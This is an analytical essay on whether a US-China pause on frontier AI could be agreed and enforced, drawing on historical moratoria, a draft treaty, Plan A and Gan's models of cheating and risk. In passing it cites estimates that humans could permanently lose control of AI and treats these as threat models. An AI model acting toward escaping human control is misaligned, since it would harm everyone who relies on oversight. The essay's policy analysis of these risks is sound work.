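In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that altered bacteria could spread resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed to resume most of the experiments under safety rules.

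Human reproductive cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning to produce a baby, and nearly thirty years later nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, which he had created with only a small team despite a similar consensus against it.

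The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit to the programme until 1992.

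Nuclear construction in the United States stalled without any agreement to halt it. Costs rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and regulators tightened the rules, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974 and ordered no more for about thirty years. But they finished many reactors already under construction, so US nuclear output roughly tripled in the meantime, and France and other countries kept building reactors.

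| Case | Profit at stake | Who had to stop | Visibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Almost none yet | A small, mostly publicly funded field | Scientists published their work | Held for seven months |
| Human cloning | Little | Any skilled laboratory | A child would be proof | Has held for nearly 30 years |
| Biological weapons | None, but military value | Governments | Easy to hide | One signatory cheated for about 20 years |
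| US nuclear power | Falling | A few dozen utilities | Impossible to hide | About 30 years without new orders |
| Frontier AI | Enormous | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Data centres are visible, research isn't | Not yet tried |

An AI halt would have one clear advantage, since few organisations would have to stop. But the biologists of 1974 gave up very little money, whereas the four largest cloud companies plan to invest over $700 billion this year, mostly because of AI. AI also has military value, which gives governments a reason to cheat. And although nobody can hide a gigawatt data centre, an outsider can't tell whether it is training a new model or serving customers. The Soviet case suggests that an AI treaty without inspections would achieve little.

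### What a treaty would need

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a halt that could last decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. The US and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

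The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models stayed under 10^26, a hundred times that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a developer could hardly complete a banned run on a cluster small enough to go unmonitored.

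Better algorithms would weaken this limit. If they reduce the computation needed for a given ability 3-fold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, then in five years 16 chips will be able to do what takes about 3,900 today. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold a year, 16 chips will be able to do what takes 1.6 million today. The draft therefore also bans research towards more capable general AI, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to catch violations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban still looks like the weakest part of the plan, since the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme of about that size.

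The response to violations would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal", which presumably include sabotage and force.

Scher and colleagues also warned in November 2025 that a halt has to start before anyone trains a dangerous system. If it starts later, governments would have to control how people run existing models, which is much more intrusive. OpenAI has since declared that GPT-6 Astra crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking, and AI has begun to speed up AI research, so a treaty signed now would probably need some of those intrusive controls.

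### Slowing down together

The best-known alternative is Plan A, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces the plan's scenario, in which superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The US and China reach a deal in 2029 and let AI advance under joint supervision to about the level of the best human experts. They pause there in 2035 and use those systems to work on safety for five years. The deal comes about a year after Kokotajlo's own median date for fully automated coding.

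Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would not have to trust each other's promises. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate old ones through sales records and power use, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. AI Futures Project thinks investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

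That estimate is plausible. If research speed follows the square root of compute, a project with 1.5% of the compute works at about 12% of the speed, and research that takes the open projects 18 months would take it about 12 years. The secret project would finish sooner if it could steal better algorithms. Plan A makes stealing them easier in one respect, because it requires companies to publish their algorithms so that everyone can see what the others are doing.

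Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Astral Codex Ten reports that equipment to show what the chips are doing would take another year or two to develop. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the cost of this equipment at single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while to convince the other that it had stopped.

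Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a government a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. Governments would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the original chip declarations. This is a good objection to calling the plan "trustless", but it is less damaging to the plan itself, because arms control treaties have the same weakness and some lasted for decades.

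### Where the US and China stand

The US and China have agreed to none of this. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements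 released afterwards.

Neither government has announced a limit on training, a count of chips or any inspections. But the incident channel resembles the first stage of the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, in which the parties build confidence and share information. The think tank IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. Such preparation would be a more useful sign of progress than another general statement about human control.

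### Why a pause gets harder to police

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long each of the two countries would have to respond if the other cheated on a deal to pause. In this scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader's work. During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips. Installed compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

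The ability to cheat improves during the pause, even though neither side's AI does. A follower that breaks the deal on the first day needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waits two years before cheating, it needs less than six months.

| When the follower starts cheating | Time it needs to catch up | Average time to detection that would deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 months | 31 months |
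| Month 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| Month 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Even detection this slow could deter cheating, because deterrence doesn't require certain detection. In Gan's example, honest cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which falls to 2.5, the value of honest cooperation, when p is 32%. Inspectors who take 31 months on average to find a violation have a 32% chance of finding it within 12 months.

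As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than that on monitoring. Under Gan's assumed costs, monitoring becomes too expensive once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost extends the deal to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start. If both countries committed to the same verified safety research, cooperation would be worth more and the deal would last until month 25.5.

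The exact dates aren't reliable, because Gan invented the payoffs and costs. The assumed growth in compute is also faster than Epoch AI's recent estimate of 2.6-fold a year. By rough scaling, the deal would last a little over two years at that slower rate, instead of 19 months. But the downward trend doesn't depend on those choices, because it comes from letting both countries add chips during the pause. A treaty that also limited chip production would slow or stop the decline.

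Real governments might want much stricter monitoring than the model requires. With a 32% chance of detection, cheating still succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to find violations within about five months on average. At Gan's prices, monitoring at that level would cost more than three times what either country is willing to pay.

In the model, a deal is also harder between equals. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and didn't depend on copying, it could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any deal at the assumed cost. America's large lead in chips may therefore make a pause easier to police now than it would be if China caught up.

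A very dangerous race can undermine the deal too. When Gan uses the high risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart its own programme, so its threat to restart isn't believable. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, but four months later monitoring is too expensive.

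### When a pause lowers the total risk

A deal that holds for a year or two could still be worthwhile, depending on what happens during and after the pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two kinds of danger. State hazard is the monthly risk from using a model of a given ability, so it continues during a pause. Step hazard is the risk from building a more capable model, so a pause suspends it.

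The scenario covers the period from fully automated coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, that period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the 75% is far above the 5–10% medians in surveys of AI researchers. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

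Gan assumes that each month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later danger. If that is right, a 12-month pause at the start, with the research compute moved to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, provided developers then follow the original path exactly a year late. Pausing later usually helps less, because the model in use is already more dangerous and less danger is left to prevent.

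This doesn't show that a pause would work so well in reality, because the benefit is largely an assumption. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan chose 8.3% so that a year's pause with ordinary safety work would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which was AI Futures Project's guess about the effect of good regulation.

Gan then considers the worst case, in which safety research achieves nothing. An early pause still lowers the risk, which is surprising. Chips accumulate while the developer waits, so it resumes with more compute and passes through the dangerous later stages faster, spending less time with each risky model. The model adds up the monthly hazards into a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.386, which gives 75%. For a 12-month pause at the start:

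change in H = danger while waiting − danger avoided later = 0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173

The probability falls from 75% to about 70%. In this model, the reduction in risk comes from catching up. The later danger that a pause avoids hardly depends on when the pause begins, but the danger of waiting rises with the ability of the AI system in use. The two are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and a later pause increases the overall risk.

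However, the early-pause result relies on the assumption that hurrying doesn't make each step more dangerous. It might, because developers would have less time to test each model before building the next. In the scenario, a developer returning from a 12-month pause passes the later stages about 40% faster. Step hazard accounts for half of the original total, or about 0.69. If it rose in proportion to speed, it would increase by roughly 0.28, more than the 0.17 reduction from the pause, so the pause would raise the risk.

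### Resuming or catching up

How fast AI would advance after a pause is therefore a central question. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple views. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays later advances by two years. In the second, developers return to the underlying trend as soon as they can, so the pause causes no lasting delay. The truth is probably in between, because developers learn from each training run and can't simply skip several model sizes.

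The result also depends on what continues during the pause. In the earlier worked example, chips contribute 4-fold growth a year and algorithms 3-fold. If developers could immediately use everything that had accumulated, a two-year pause in frontier training would have the following effects.

| What continues during the pause | Lasting delay |
|---|---|
| Neither chip building nor research | 24 months |
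| Research only | 13 months |
| Chip building only | 11 months |
| Both | None |

A ban on large training runs alone could achieve very little in the long term, but one that also covered chips and research would have almost its full effect.

AI Impacts suggests asking how well a developer could carry out a training run far larger than any before it. If a sudden hundredfold increase in scale produced a model as good as one built up in stages, that would support the catch-up view. xAI's rise is some evidence for this view, since within two years of its launch it had used a huge number of chips to train a model comparable to the leaders'. But xAI could copy methods that others had already tested, which the leaders couldn't do after a worldwide pause.

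The recent company pauses are too short to show whether AI progress catches up after a halt. At the past year's pace, six weeks of progress amounts to about two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than the margin of error of most scores. A better test would be a Chinese developer that suddenly got many more chips after years of scarcity. If its models quickly reached the level expected from its new hardware, the case for catch-up would be much stronger.

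### Is a temporary pause worth it?

The strongest argument for a temporary pause is that safety research, better security and new institutions would outlast it. A model may arrive on the same date it would have without the pause, but people would understand it better. AI Impacts adds that time is more valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, because researchers can then study systems close to the ones that worry them. Scher and colleagues think even five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough.

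The benefit of a pause depends largely on whether one safe developer can protect everyone else. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a two-year joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the danger ends as soon as the first country completes its development. If the other country's development remains dangerous, the chance falls only to 79%.

One argument against a pause is that the agreement behind it may not last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes Plan A's designers as expecting that even a well-run total halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and start another race.

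That race could be much faster than the one the treaty stopped. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises the plan for letting chips accumulate while it holds back software. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

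AI Futures Project recognises the danger and proposes that each country build new data centres where its rival could seize them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal ended, each side would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. This might work, but it requires governments to spend trillions of dollars on hardware they may have to destroy, and to be willing to destroy it during a crisis. One commenter on the plan prefers to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years. That would leave much less compute for a race, but also less for safety research.

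A pause by one country can backfire even without a sudden collapse. In Gan's model, a cap on monthly risk that binds only the leader raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development and lets a less careful rival catch up.

How a pause ends may matter as much as its length. AI Impacts suggests raising a ceiling on training gradually instead of removing it on a fixed date, so that developers put their accumulated chips to use in small steps. That would avoid much of the danger of rapid catch-up, but only if the governments are still cooperating when the pause ends.
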